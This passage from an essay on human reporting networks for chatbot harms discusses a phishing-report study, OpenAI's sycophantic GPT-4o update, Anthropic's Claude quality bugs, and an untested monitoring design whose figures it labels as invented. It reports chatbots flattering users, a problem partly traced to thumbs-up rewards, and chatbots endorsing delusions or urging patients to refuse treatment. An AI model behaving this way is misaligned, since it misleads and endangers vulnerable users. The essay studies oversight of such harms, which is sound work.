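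Of the emails that employees reported, 68% were malicious, and 79% were either malicious or spam. Software checked the reports first, so IT staff had to decide on only 689 of the 7,191 reports about emails outside the exercise, or about 1.5 a day. They overturned the software's verdict on 50. In the last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing emails, all of which had got past the company's first filter. The reports-first arrangement worked very well here, as software then searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

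Reporting did not decline significantly over the 15 months, although 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer. Employees who received positive feedback reported more, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. Lain and colleagues moved some people who had reported only harmless emails from the feedback group to the comparison group, and these people were probably less active reporters to begin with.

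Noticing a problem is harder for relatives of chatbot users than for these employees, who can judge an email in seconds. A sister may need weeks to decide that something is wrong. In this study, only 6% of employees who fell for a simulated email and received no training page afterwards reported it immediately. A network for chatbot harm should therefore rely mainly on people other than the victims to notice it.

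### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had human warnings before it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI checks new models with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, and trials with a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

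OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts because the trial results were positive, a decision it now says was wrong. In effect, it required measurements to confirm the doubts before it would act on them. Such a rule prevents many false alarms but also misses many real problems. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so they could not have confirmed these doubts.

The trial users also gave human feedback, but a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training the update, and thinks this may have contributed to the problem. Collecting more ratings would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A tester who has used many versions of a model and can describe what has changed provides much better evidence.

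The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was faulty, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A response within three days is quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

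OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative concerns, even when the measurements look good. That should catch more problems, but it will also cause some unnecessary delays. Outsiders can't judge how many delays to expect, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless.

### The Claude faults

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. These were faults in quality, with no known injuries, but they show how user reports and automated tests can diverge. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's own account, traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

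- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers.
- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Also from 25 August, an update triggered a hidden fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began and six days after complaints jumped.

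Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Another is that the error, which sent some requests to the wrong server, tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because their later requests were likely to go to the same server. An average over all requests would hardly change, even though a few users had serious problems. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

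The complaints were also hard to interpret because each bug had different symptoms, so users contradicted one another. Willison (2025) notes that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded, which gives a company some reason to discount them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A report with the conversation attached therefore helps by both describing the problem and letting an engineer examine it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed community reports with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs.

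Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that customers use, but in spring 2026 users again noticed problems first. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them comparing anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts for weeks to work out what had changed in Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes: a reduction in how long the model reasoned by default (4 March to 7 April), a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning (26 March to 10 April), and an instruction to write shorter answers (16 to 20 April).

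Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Engineers later removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction to write shorter answers reduced performance by 3%, so Anthropic removed that instruction. Automated tests found this fault after complaints had prompted a more specific search, though weeks of general testing had missed it.

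### A design for delusions that a chatbot endorses

Nobody has tested the following design, and all its planning figures are invented. It covers one harm, a new or clearly worse delusion in someone who used a chatbot for at least an hour a day during the previous month. It would use the possible, probable and confirmed grades described earlier, so a probable case would need a clinician's diagnosis and a confirmed case would also need a transcript.

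The network would recruit 140 psychiatric emergency services serving a mix of ages and languages. Each week, every service would report how many new patients it saw, how many it asked about chatbots, how many used them and how many were cases, entering zero when there were none. Relatives could report through a short public form. Chatbot companies would supply each model version's weekly rate of replies that endorse implausible beliefs, along with user numbers and the date of every update. Hospitals would add counts from keyword searches of their notes.

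A public body that does not regulate AI should run the network, as NASA does for aviation reports. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The staff would follow these rules:

| What arrives | What staff do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A probable or confirmed case | Ask the company to preserve the conversations and, if the patient agrees, to say whether its software had flagged them | 2 working days |
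| Nine or more cases in four weeks involving one company's chatbot | Send the company and the health authority a precise question for the company to test across all its records | 1 day to send, 7 days to answer |
| A rise of half or more in a chatbot's rate of endorsing implausible beliefs | Ask the services to question patients about that chatbot and one other for two weeks | Start within 2 days |
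| A death, or a patient whom a chatbot is still urging to refuse treatment | Telephone the company and the health authority | Same day |

The first rule matters because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, investigators need to know how the person used the system and what had recently changed in it. The threshold of nine assumes that each service sees 40 new chatbot users a week, that one in 2,000 of them is a case, that clinicians report 70% of cases and that half involve the company in question. Under these assumptions, the network would raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal four-week periods. It would detect a tripling of cases 83% of the time, but a doubling only 39%.

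The seven-day limit comes from the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. No law requires a company to answer such a question within a week, so companies would have to agree to the limit in advance. An independent evaluator with access to the company's systems should check the search. If the company can't rule out a problem in a week, it should return to its previous model while it keeps looking. That would usually cause little disruption and be easy to undo, like the pause in rotavirus vaccination.

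### A trial of the design

A trial could run for 15 months. Half the services, chosen at random, would start immediately and the rest six months later. Reports from the late starters during those six months would show how many cases clinicians report without being asked. The trial would include about 291,000 patients who use chatbots. Of these, 146 would be cases, and the services would report about 102 of them.

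To measure how many cases the network added, the companies would check which of the 102 cases their software had flagged. If the software had missed 40%, the network would have added about 41 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the missed share would be roughly 31% to 50%, and wider if some patients refused to let a company check their accounts. Auditors should also review a random sample of patient records to estimate how many cases the services missed.

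It is harder to measure how many days the network saves. For each case, researchers could compare the date of the clinic's report with the date on which a person at the company first read a flagged conversation, since an alert that nobody read shouldn't count as a detection. But there may be only one or two harmful updates in 15 months, too few to show whether the network speeds up the response to them. The organisers could add drills, much as Lain and colleagues used simulated emails. They would send invented case reports to the network's inbox on unannounced dates and time how long staff took to send the company the right question.

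If the questions take two minutes per patient and staff time costs $60 an hour, asking them would cost about $580,000. With another $900,000 for analysts and coordination, each of the 41 added cases would cost about $36,000. That is a lot for one case, but it could be good value if the case helped a company correct a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

The organisers should decide before the trial what result would make them stop. For example, if company staff had read flagged conversations from at least 90% of the cases that clinics reported, and had done so before the clinics reported them, the money would be better spent on more reviewers at the companies.
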